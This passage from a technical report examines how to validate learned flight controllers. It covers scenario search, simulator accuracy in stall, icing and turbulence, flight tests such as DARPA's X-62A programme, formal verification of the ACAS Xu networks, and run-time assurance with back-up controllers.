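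### A search that finds nothing

When the search by Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision, they could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed one. More computing time makes a miss less likely, but it does not give the probability of a near mid-air collision. The 3/n rule does not apply because the search chooses each run based on earlier results instead of drawing runs independently from f.

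Katz and colleagues distinguish stress testing from formal methods, which consider every possible outcome under stated assumptions and can therefore prove that a failure is impossible within the model. For the networks that compress the ACAS X tables, such a method can check that the network always recommends a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. This guarantee covers only one decision in a defined region. Proving that a whole flight is safe is much harder, because the proof must also cover the aircraft's motion and all later decisions.

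To measure how well a search finds known faults, engineers can plant some in copies of the controller, such as a reversed response in a narrow range of speeds, and count how many the search finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find faults in the real controller is weak evidence that there are none. A search that finds nearly all of them is probably good at finding faults of that kind, but faults that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

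### Keeping some scenarios unseen

After a search finds failures, developers usually add them to the training data or adjust the controller until it passes. This is the purpose of the search, but it makes later passes on the same scenarios harder to interpret. If a controller fails 10 of 100 scenarios and then passes all 100 after retraining, those results can't show whether it has improved in general or only learned those 10 cases.

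Developers can also overfit to scenarios without training on them, by using them to choose a controller. Suppose they produce 20 versions of a controller, each with a true failure rate of 5 percent, and test them all on the same 100 new scenarios. Each version has a 0.6 percent chance of passing every test. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes them all is 11 percent. If the developers choose that version and apply the 3/n rule, they will claim a failure rate below 3 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

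Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month process in which the developers of ACAS X alternated between evaluating the system in simulation and adjusting its logic, by hand or automatically. They do not report that this led to overfitting. Others in the aviation community often evaluate a collision-avoidance system independently of its design team, which provides some protection against overfitting. Using several sets of encounters also helps. In the figures that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54 percent compared with TCAS, depending on the set.

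The usual remedy is to hold back some scenarios until the developers have finished the controller. An independent team should keep these scenarios and report only whether the controller passed, or describe failures in general terms, as Durand and colleagues suggested for the runway detector. If developers receive the details and retrain the controller, those scenarios become development data and the team needs new ones for the next version.

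Training and test scenarios must come from different events, so the team should hold back whole storms, accidents or types of sensor fault for testing. If developers train on a reconstructed storm with its gusts strengthened by 10 percent, the same storm strengthened by 12 percent is hardly a new test. The NADIR plan has only four wind profiles, and holding back two would leave very little for either training or testing, so engineers would need to reconstruct more events.

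The independent team can also run a new search on the finished controller, using different starting conditions and a different search method. The search should cover conditions close to each repaired failure as well as conditions far from it. If the original controller failed when a gust arrived two seconds before the flare, the team can test gusts at 0.1-second intervals from one to three seconds before the flare. If the repaired controller handles the gust only at two seconds, it has learned that one scenario and still has the underlying weakness.

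## Whether the simulator is right in extreme conditions

Rare-event simulation and scenario search assume that the simulator behaves like the aircraft. If it models the wing, ice or gusts incorrectly, a controller that fails in one in a million simulated wind-shear landings may fail in one in a thousand real ones, and more runs will not reveal the error. Engineers can trust a simulator most within its validity envelope, the range of flight conditions in which they have checked it against measured data. For most aircraft, that range ends close to the conditions that matter most for safety.

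### Where the simulator's numbers come from

A simulator moves its aircraft by calculating forces and moments many times a second. The moment that pitches the nose up or down, for example, is

M = ½ρV² × S × c × C_m

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the area of the wing and c its average width from front to back. Engineers can measure all of these easily. The hard part is the coefficient C_m, which depends on the angle of attack, the rate of pitch, the elevator, the flaps, the speed relative to sound and more. Simulators store C_m in large tables, along with similar coefficients for lift, drag, roll and yaw.

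The tables combine three kinds of evidence. Wind tunnels supply much of it, but they usually test small scale models, and the tunnel walls and the model's support disturb the air. Calculation fills the gaps between tunnel measurements. Programs that run fast enough for routine use average out the small swirls in the flow, which works well until the air separates from the wing's surface, when the results become poor. In flight tests, a pilot makes a known control movement, instruments record the response, and engineers adjust the coefficients until the simulator responds the same way. This is the best evidence, but it exists only for conditions that somebody has flown. Test teams rarely hold a large aircraft deep in a stall, so flight data are scarcest where tunnels and calculations are least reliable.

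Aerodynamics is only one part of the simulator. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes a controller trained on a validated model of the Cessna Citation 500 business jet, built from recorded flight data. But the simulated sensors were perfect, and the actuators had only a simple lag and limits on their travel. A controller could do well in this simulator without handling a noisy or late measurement.

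### Stall

Below the stall, most coefficients change almost linearly with the angle of attack, so a few measurements describe a wide range. Past the stall, the air separates from the wing, and lift depends on both the angle and how quickly the wing reached it. A table that uses only the current angle cannot represent that history. The two wings also rarely stall at exactly the same moment, so the aircraft tends to roll, and stalls entered in the same way can turn out differently.

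Past the stall, small errors can reverse a simulator's prediction. In normal flight, a roll tends to slow down because the descending wing meets the air at a higher angle and produces more lift. Past the stall, a higher angle can produce less lift, which makes the roll speed up. Suppose the roll rate changes at a rate of L times its current value. If L is −0.2 per second, a roll of 1 degree per second slows to 0.14 degrees per second after ten seconds, but if L is +0.2, it speeds up to 7.4. An error of 0.4 per second in L might be acceptable in normal flight, where L is typically much more negative, but past the stall it can make the simulator predict that a growing roll will die down.

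Since 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise full stalls in simulators, and the FAA standard for those simulators calls for a stall model that extends about ten degrees of angle of attack past the stall. Because flight data are scarce, the standard relies partly on a pilot with suitable experience to judge whether the model is representative. That is reasonable for teaching people to recognise a stall and lower the nose, but a learned controller responds to the exact numbers the simulator produces, which can be wrong even when the stall feels right to an expert.

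*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a spin-recovery controller that combines a learned policy with a conventional control law. The trials began from random airspeeds, angles of attack, sideslips and rotation rates. For two of the three controlled quantities, the average final error was between −0.01 and 0.02 degrees. These results are good evidence that the controller can handle many starting points on the simulated aircraft, but more trials on the same model would not help establish whether a real aircraft spins in the same way.

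### Ice

To simulate icing, engineers must predict the shape of the ice and then its effect on the airflow. The shape depends on temperature, droplet size, the amount of water in the cloud and the time spent there, and a small change in these conditions can produce a pair of horn-shaped ridges instead of a smooth layer. Engineers test some shapes in wind tunnels, and test pilots fly with artificial ice glued to the wings, but these tests cover only a few of the many possible shapes.

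A simulator could include icing and still omit the effect that causes a crash, as an accident in 1994 shows. Near Roselawn, Indiana, an ATR 72 airliner flew through unusually large droplets of supercooled water, which froze in a ridge behind the inflatable boots that clear ice from the front of the wing. The ridge disturbed the airflow, which pulled the ailerons to one side, and the aircraft rolled out of control. All 68 people on board died. The droplets were larger than those in the icing conditions that the certification rules then covered. Many simple icing models only reduce lift and add drag. A learned controller could train extensively in "severe icing" with such a model and never encounter ailerons that move without a command.

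### Turbulence

Engineers usually generate turbulence from a spectrum, a curve that gives the strength of gusts of each size. Two forms are standard. For gusts along the direction of flight, they are

Dryden: Φ(Ω) = σ² × (2L/π) / (1 + (LΩ)²)

von Kármán: Φ(Ω) = σ² × (2L/π) / (1 + (1.339LΩ)²)^(5/6)

Here σ is the typical strength of the gusts, L is a length that sets the size of the largest ones, and Ω is higher for smaller gusts. The von Kármán form fits measurements of small gusts better, but the Dryden form is easier to program because a simple filter can turn random numbers into wind with that spectrum.

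In both cases the usual result is Gaussian, meaning that gust strengths follow a normal curve with a constant σ. Real turbulence comes in patches. In the airliner reports, for example, it clustered near high, cold cloud tops in winter. In the 1950s, Harry Press and colleagues accounted for this by letting σ vary from patch to patch. If σ follows the positive half of a normal curve with scale b, the rate at which gusts exceed a strength y is

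N₀ × e^(−y/b) instead of N₀ × e^(−y²/(2b²))

where N₀ is the rate for gusts of any strength. The exponential form matches records of gust loads on aircraft much better. Both formulas describe air with the same average gust energy, but the first gives about 1,800 times as many gusts above 5b. A simulator that uses a single average σ would leave nearly all of them out.

Turbulence is also uneven within a patch. Wind measurements show many more abrupt changes over short distances than a Gaussian distribution predicts. A spectrum does not show this unevenness, because two winds can have the same spectrum even if one spreads its energy evenly and the other concentrates it in a burst. Engineers can improve on the Gaussian model by varying σ during a flight, adding single large gusts, or using reconstructed winds such as the four Airbus profiles. They also need to decide whether to apply a gust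 to the whole aircraft at once. Many simulators do, but a gust narrower than the wingspan lifts one wing and rolls the aircraft.

### Learning from the simulator's mistakes

Simulator errors can harm a learned controller more than a conventional one. Reinforcement learning favors whatever commands earn high scores, including those that score well only because of a mistake in the simulator's tables. Suppose the lift table ends at an angle of attack of 25 degrees and the simulator uses the last value for anything higher. The simulated wing then never fully stalls, and the controller may learn to stop a descent by pulling the nose up to 40 degrees. On a real aircraft, the same command would deepen the stall.

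Choosing the best of many policies has a similar effect. If 100 policies would fly equally well, and a simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the policy with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is, on average. With longer training, the program tries more policies and has more chances to find a favourable error.

Engineers usually guard against this by varying the simulator during training, for example by changing each aerodynamic coefficient by up to 20 percent between runs, so that the policy can't rely on one particular value. This works only for the parameters they vary. If every version of the simulator uses the same aerodynamic table ending at 25 degrees angle of attack, the policy can exploit the same errors beyond that angle in all of them. Engineers can also fly the finished policy in a second simulator built by another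 team and log every time the aircraft leaves the validity envelope. Disagreement between the two simulators is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative if both teams used the same wind-tunnel data.

### Extending the envelope in flight

O'Connor's *The Right Stuff for AI* describes how flight testers extend a validity envelope. They begin where they have most confidence in the design and its models, often with little more than a takeoff, a short circuit and a landing, then move to more demanding conditions in steps. Before each step, engineers predict the aircraft's response. If the flight differs from the prediction by more than they expected, they stop and correct the model before continuing.

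The size of these steps is harder to choose for a learned controller, because a network's response may change sharply between, say, 12 and 13 degrees angle of attack. O'Connor also notes that the envelope of a system that keeps learning may keep changing, which would make earlier steps less useful.

Testers can take larger risks with small aircraft. NASA's AirSTAR project flew a 5.5 percent scale model of a twin-engined airliner, with the pilot on the ground, to study stalls and loss of control. Engineers scaled its weight and mass distribution as well as its shape, so that it would move like the full-sized aircraft. At that scale, the model has to fly at √0.055, or 23 percent, of the full-scale speed, and its motions happen about 4.3 times as fast, so a controller must also work about four times as quickly. The Reynolds number, which influences where air separates from the wing, falls to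 about 1/78 of its full-scale value. Testers can therefore learn from the model that the aircraft rolls violently at the stall, but they can't learn the exact angle of attack at which the full-sized aircraft will do so.

Some full-sized aircraft can imitate how others handle, including the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. In general, a computer on board calculates how the other aircraft would respond to a command, then moves the real control surfaces to produce that response. This exposes a learned controller to real sensors, delays and gusts. It doesn't check the other aircraft's aerodynamics, because the imitation uses the same tables as the simulator, and the X-62A can't reproduce motions that an F-16 can't fly.

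Testers can also generate wind indoors. In the 2022 Neural-Fly experiment, researchers at the California Institute of Technology flew a drone in front of a wall of fans. Its controller used a network trained on 12 minutes of flight data, in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, and adjusted the network's final layer during flight. The drone then flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, which exert roughly four times as much force on a given shape as winds of 6.1 metres per second. This shows that a learned model can work beyond its training data when the physics changes smoothly. However, fans cannot produce the kind of microburst that endangers an airliner, and the drone did not experience anything comparable to a stall.

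### Learned controllers on a fighter

The best-known flights of learned controllers were on the X-62A under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot in all five simulated dogfights, but according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its wins were therefore no evidence that it would fly acceptably near another aircraft.

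Agents from four developers first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish the size of those differences. It had skipped a planned phase with subscale aircraft, which saved a year or more.

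The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023, an agent flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during these dogfights. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights tested a series of different systems and their results can't be combined as evidence for the last one.

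As the team intended, data from the flights went back into the simulator for further training, according to Fortune (2024). The article quotes the chief test pilot, Bill Gray, as saying that until you fly "it's all guesswork". An official from a related Air Force programme told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the programme could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

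*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the difficulties of combat that the flights still left out. The Air Force addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet, and that the X-62A made 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts the 27 intercepts took. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel test that month of rules that stop an agent from crossing limits set by the operator.

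Another project, Have Remy, trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that its developers began with dozens of agents in simplified, randomised scenarios. The Aviationist (2026) describes billions of simulated missions, tests in a detailed F-16 simulator, and then more than 100 test points in flight near the limits of the aircraft's envelope. Lockheed Martin claims that the flights demonstrated robust transfer from simulation, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this. The project also tried using algorithms to measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in the simulator, which is useful for validation.

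Testing is spreading beyond the X-62A. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, and that the Air Force had converted a group of F-16s. Several similar aircraft could collect far more comparisons between simulation and flight than a single X-62A.

### Controllers that learn in the air

NASA had already put neural networks on a modified F-15 and got different results in simulation and in flight. The network learned while the aircraft flew and added corrections to a conventional controller after damage. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested it in an F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. When one of the small surfaces ahead of the wing failed, the estimated uncertainty in the network's output rose suddenly, then fell as the network adapted. The network reduced the disturbance from some failures, had no effect on others,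 and did not noticeably change the aircraft's pitch response to the pilot.

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that tests with faulty control surfaces between 2006 and 2008 had results ranging from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional roll oscillations caused by the pilot. These oscillations occur when the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response. The simulations by Gupta and colleagues had examined pitch, so they could not have predicted a problem in roll. Their one warning was that a simple model engineers use to judge handling fitted the healthy aircraft well but the damaged one less well, and the equivalent delay in the response rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds.

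Konatala, Milz and colleagues, a Dutch and German team, later flew a reinforcement-learning controller on Delft University of Technology's Cessna Citation II (*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, 2024). The controller started each trial with no prior information about the aircraft. It moved the controls in a set pattern for 20 to 25 seconds, fitted a simple linear model to the response, and used that model to learn to follow commands for pitch or roll rate.

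The team ran 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023, and 16 met the specification. In two of the five failures, the controller learned a model with the wrong sign, which in one case made it issue inverted commands. In two others the aircraft drifted out of level flight after the learning period, and in the fifth it oscillated. All five failures were among the first ten trials, in which the controller learned the model, then trained, then flew with fixed parameters. In the last 11 trials the controller learned continuously, and all of them succeeded, including trials with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees. Eleven successes with no failures are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 24 percent.

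*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes these flight trials as the first of their kind for this class of aircraft. They give limited evidence of the gap between simulation and flight. The team used desktop simulations and ground tests to find the shortest trial in which the controller could learn, but in flight the learning period was too short in two of the August 2023 trials. The trials also stayed well within the normal envelope, at about 91 to 106 metres per second and 2,000 to 3,650 metres, and the controller handled one axis at a time. It is intended for recovery from failures, but none of the trials included a failure.

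### Numbers from smaller vehicles

The clearest published comparison of simulation with real flight comes from drones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tests several controllers in both, using a score that multiplies each tracking error by the time at which it occurs, so slow corrections are penalized more. Every controller scored 35 to 60 percent worse in flight. All of them still settled on the commanded value with no lasting error, but they took longer to get there. A test that checked only the final position would have missed this difference.

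Ordinary test flights can also enter conditions that training left out. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft trained to fly into a target. The first flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the simulator or the aircraft's perception was causing the problem. They then removed the perception problem by giving the controller a virtual target, and it intercepted successfully. They report six runs against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. Each simulated run had ended at the target, so the controller had no training for what came after. The real aircraft kept flying, and in three of the six stationary runs it passed through the target and turned hard to find it again.

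Other recent transfers from simulation to real vehicles were tested in mild conditions. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a quadcopter that flew without retuning in an indoor space 8 metres square and 5 metres high, with cameras measuring its position 200 times a second. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) describes a learned controller that undocked Astrobee, a small free-flying robot, on the International Space Station. The robot stopped short of its half-metre target but within the permitted margin. Neither vehicle faced wind, and engineers cannot use either test to check whether a simulator models a stall correctly.

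### Modelling the difference

Engineers can estimate how wrong a simulator is in each condition instead of declaring it valid or invalid. He, Lee and Davies (2012) propose this for adaptive controllers with networks that learn during flight, in *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*. Their Bayesian method builds a non-linear model of the system and quantifies the uncertainty in the difference between the model's behaviour and the tested system's. They argue that ordinary flight testing finds unsafe regions too slowly and cannot give guarantees when the pilot and controller both adapt.

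A common way to write such a method is

flight result at x = simulator result at x + δ(x) + measurement noise

where δ(x) is the simulator's error in condition x. Engineers can represent δ by a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that serves as a surrogate in rare-event simulation. Suppose they expect errors in lift of about 10 percent before any flight, and a correlation of 0.61 between errors at angles of attack 4 degrees apart. They then measure the error precisely at 12 degrees:

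| Angle of attack | Remaining uncertainty in lift (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 12° | 0% |
| 14° | 4.7% |
| 16° | 8.0% |
| 20° | 9.9% |

Four degrees beyond the last flight, most of the original uncertainty remains, and at 20 degrees the flight data barely reduce it. Engineers can use such a table to decide how far to go in the next step. But the starting assumptions limit its value, because both the 10 percent and the correlation probably come from experience below the stall. If the wing stalls at 15 degrees, the true error at 16 could be 50 percent, and the model would give that almost no probability.

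### Warning the test pilot

Test pilots need to know when to abandon a manoeuvre while the aircraft's characteristics are still uncertain. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor that learns from simulation when to abandon one. They tested it on a rudder manoeuvre, one second in each direction, with a limit of 0.5 g on sideways acceleration. They simulated the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft characteristics until 50 runs had exceeded the limit.

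For each of those 50 runs, they recorded the measurements 0.25 seconds before the limit was broken. A linear formula uses the last three sets of measurements to predict the next quarter-second. The monitor then compares the prediction with stored examples from safe and unsafe runs:

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

A low score means danger. To set the alarm threshold, Feldman and colleagues calculate a similar score for each of the N unsafe runs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the acceptable share of missed warnings. With 50 unsafe runs and ε of 10 percent, k is 46. If a new unsafe flight is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, its score will be at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 46/51, or just over 90 percent. This method,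 conformal prediction, does not assume any particular probability distribution.

The researchers trained the monitor on ten separate data sets and tested it on 500 runs. It missed no more warnings than ε allowed and kept false alarms low. A simpler monitor, which predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the limit, also did well. However, it needs a limit that the computer can check during flight, whereas the full method could learn from judgements that a structural engineer or a pilot makes afterwards.

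The guarantee applies only to flights that resemble the simulated ones. The aircraft model was linear, so it could not simulate a stall, and the real aircraft's characteristics must fall within the range that the researchers sampled. With 50 unsafe runs, the guaranteed miss rate cannot be below 1/51, or about 2 percent. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 would require 999 unsafe runs. A warning of 0.25 seconds gives a person roughly enough time to react to a simple signal, but leaves no time for the aircraft to respond. A monitor connected directly to a back-up controller could make better use of the warning.

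### Correcting simulations with a few real flights

A few real flights can correct the average of many simulated ones. Suppose engineers simulate N conditions drawn from the operating distribution f. They also make n flights in conditions drawn from f and simulate each of those flights as closely as they can. If s is the simulated result and y the real one, the corrected average is

(mean of s over the N simulations) + (mean of y − s over the n pairs)

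A constant error in the simulator cancels out, even if it is large. The variance of the estimate is Var(s)/N + Var(y − s)/n. Running many simulations makes the first term almost zero, so accuracy then depends on how much the difference y − s varies from case to case.

Suppose the rate of descent at touchdown has a standard deviation of 1 foot per second between landings, while the difference between flight and simulation has a standard deviation of only 0.3. With 30 flights alone, the standard error of the average rate is 0.18. Pairing the same flights with simulations, and running a large number of simulations, reduces it to 0.055. Reaching that accuracy with flights alone would take about 330 of them.

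The published flights of learned controllers described above do not give results in this form. Robotics researchers are further ahead. Since 2025, they have used the same correction, which they call prediction-powered inference, to combine many simulated trials of robot arms with far fewer real ones. Real trials are easier to repeat with robot arms than with aircraft, because an arm can drop an object hundreds of times at little cost.

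Pairing requires engineers to measure the conditions of each flight, especially the wind, well enough to simulate them, because anything they don't measure adds scatter to the differences. As with held-back scenarios, they must also keep the paired flights separate from those used to tune the simulator. That is hard in projects like Have Remy, where engineers repeatedly adjusted the simulation to match the flights and then flew again.

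For a yes-or-no result such as a broken safety limit, pairing helps very little. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure in a million landings, and 30 real landings and their paired simulations all end without a failure. The correction and its apparent standard error are then both zero. But when all n pairs match, the mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so the true failure rate could be close to 10 percent. Have Remy had just over 100 test points, and even if all of them had been independent and matched their simulations, the upper bound would be about 3 percent. To confirm a rate near one in a million, engineers would need about three million pairs, which is as many real landings as they would need without a simulator.

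Continuous measurements contain more information, because each landing shows how far the simulator was off even when nothing fails. In the earlier touchdown example, 1 percent of landings exceeded 6 feet per second, by an average of 0.5, and an exponential tail put the chance of exceeding the limit of 10 at 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose those landings were simulated, and 30 pairs of simulated and real landings show that real touchdowns are 0.4 feet per second harder on average. If the difference is the same at every rate of descent, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, and accounting for the scatter in the differences raises it to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The uncertainty in the 0.4 average changes this estimate by only about 25 percent either way.

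That precision depends on the assumption about the difference. If the simulator is off by 0.4 feet per second in ordinary landings but by 2 in very hard ones, the true chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, some 25 times higher. The 30 flights have only about a one-in-four chance of including a landing whose simulated touchdown exceeds 6 feet per second, so they probably wouldn't reveal the larger error. To check for it, engineers would have to compare real and simulated landings in the gusts that cause hard landings, increasing the gust strength in small steps and stopping when the risk to the crew becomes too great. Beyond that point, the correction depends on a model of how the simulator's error grows.

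## Restricting the controller where evidence is missing

Some conditions are too dangerous to fly in and too poorly understood to simulate reliably. Engineers can still limit what a learned controller may do in them, so that the safety argument depends less on how often the controller would fail. They can prove that its network follows a rule for every input in a given region, use a monitor that switches to a simpler back-up controller when danger is near, or keep the learned controller out of untested conditions. They then need evidence about the rule, the monitor or the back-up, which is sometimes easier to get.

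### Proving a rule for every input

Formal verification treats a trained network as a formula and checks whether any input in a stated region can produce an unwanted output. A program called a solver either finds such an input, known as a counterexample, or proves that the region contains none. A proof covers rare inputs as fully as common ones, so engineers don't need to estimate the probability of that output within the region.

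*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a solver of the same name to the 45 networks that compress the ACAS Xu tables. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe an encounter. Under one rule, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The solver took about eight hours of computing to prove that all 42 networks covered by this rule satisfy it.

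Each neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the solver knew which case applied to each neuron, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Reluplex starts with a trial solution in which some neurons have the wrong output and repairs them one at a time. It examines a neuron's two cases separately only when repeated repairs fail, which it often needed to do for only about a tenth of the neurons.

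Reluplex also found unwanted behaviour. When the aircraft were far apart in altitude and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to continue that turn or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another rule failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the rule was too strict. Reluplex ran out of time on some questions, and because it used rounded arithmetic, its team did not claim that its proofs were free of numerical error.

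Each of these rules covers only a single output. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks whole encounters. It starts from every possible near mid-air collision and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. A sequence of states that reaches the edge of the system's range, about 10 nautical miles, is a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. To keep the number of states finite, the method rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

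The assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the drone responded to commands immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually within a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks and no rounding. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back into that path.

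Bak and Tran could prove safety at drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), but only for the rounded version of the system. They found that the original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second, in an encounter where the aircraft were also closing vertically. Random simulation would probably have missed it, because in 150 million random encounters of that kind, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

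*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar weakness that Collins Aerospace engineers found in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Verification becomes much harder as networks grow, because the number of cases can double with every neuron. Networks that process camera images are far larger than those in ACAS Xu, and a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels gives them 786,432 input numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network. The rule to be verified is also hard to write, since nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images show a runway. A proof about the network also assumes that the model of the aircraft is right. If ice halves the turn rate, a proof that the aircraft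 turns away in time no longer applies.

### Storing the network's mistakes

If engineers know the right output for every input, they can list the network's mistakes and correct each one. A safety net stores these corrections in a small table. The software checks the table first and runs the network only if the table has no entry for the current situation.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Both are simplified research versions of ACAS X. The researchers trained networks on every point of the original decision tables, compared all the outputs with the tables, and stored the points where they differed:

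| System | Grid points | Correct without the safety net | Networks and safety net together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, and a poor network only makes the stored table larger. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's requirement for a bound on how well a network generalises, because they have checked every input on the grid and the remaining error is zero.

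The guarantee does not cover states between grid points, which the software treats as the nearest grid point even though the best advisory may differ. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu used formal tools to check whole boxes of states, but only for one speed per aircraft. HorizontalCAS also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu has about 10,000 times as many states per network.

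The study reports large memory savings compared with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X tables need, but the reduced tables it used were much smaller to begin with. A plain list with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than either safety net. The study is therefore better evidence for the method than for the memory saving. It projects that a more compact format would bring VerticalCAS down to about 20 MiB.

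A safety net also reproduces any mistake in the original table. Most learned controllers have no such table, because engineers who knew the right elevator command for every possible stall would not need to train a network to find it.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance is designed for a learned controller that may sometimes issue a dangerous command. A monitor tracks the aircraft, and a switching rule determines when a back-up controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the back-up need not be as capable as the learned controller. It may fly less efficiently or abandon the mission, as long as it keeps the aircraft safe.

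The switch has to happen while the back-up can still recover. Suppose an aircraft is descending at v metres per second towards a minimum height, and the back-up can slow the descent by a metres per second every second. If the switch takes d seconds, the aircraft loses

v × d + v²/(2a)

metres before it levels off. At 30 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a = 5, that is 105 metres. A monitor that intervenes 120 metres above the minimum is just in time. If a downdraught halves a, the aircraft needs 195 metres and the same monitor acts far too late. A better monitor repeatedly calculates where the aircraft could go next, but it must do so fast enough to run in flight and needs a good estimate of a.

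The software can also adjust each command instead of switching. A filter based on a control barrier function limits how fast the aircraft may descend towards its minimum altitude, for example to a tenth of the remaining height per second. The aircraft may then descend at up to 30 metres per second when it is 300 metres above the minimum, but only at up to 10 when it is 100 metres above. The filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as this limit requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies such filters to the X-62A.

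If the aircraft breaks a safety limit, either the monitor did not switch and the learned controller caused the failure, or the monitor switched and the back-up failed. So the total risk is at most

P(unsafe command and no switch) + P(switch and back-up fails)

Each term is the probability that two things happen on the same flight. Engineers may be tempted to measure the separate failure rates and multiply them, but this works only if the failures are independent. Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a violent storm, which confuses the learned controller, corrupts the monitor's sensors and weakens the back-up's control:

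| Event | Ordinary flight | Storm flight | Average over all flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller gives an unsafe command | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor misses an unsafe command | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Back-up fails after a switch | 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the averages gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ × (1.0 × 10⁻³ + 1.2 × 10⁻⁴), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. But in a storm the chance of a missed unsafe command is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance of a switch followed by a back-up failure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. Storms alone therefore contribute 10⁻⁴ × 0.14, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight. The true risk is about 200 times the figure from the averages, even if the three failures are independent within each storm.

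Unnecessary switches add to the second term. If the monitor switches without cause on one ordinary flight in 100, and the back-up fails after one switch in 10,000, these switches add 10⁻⁶ per flight, about 15 times the estimate from multiplying averages. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed commands but puts the back-up in control more often.

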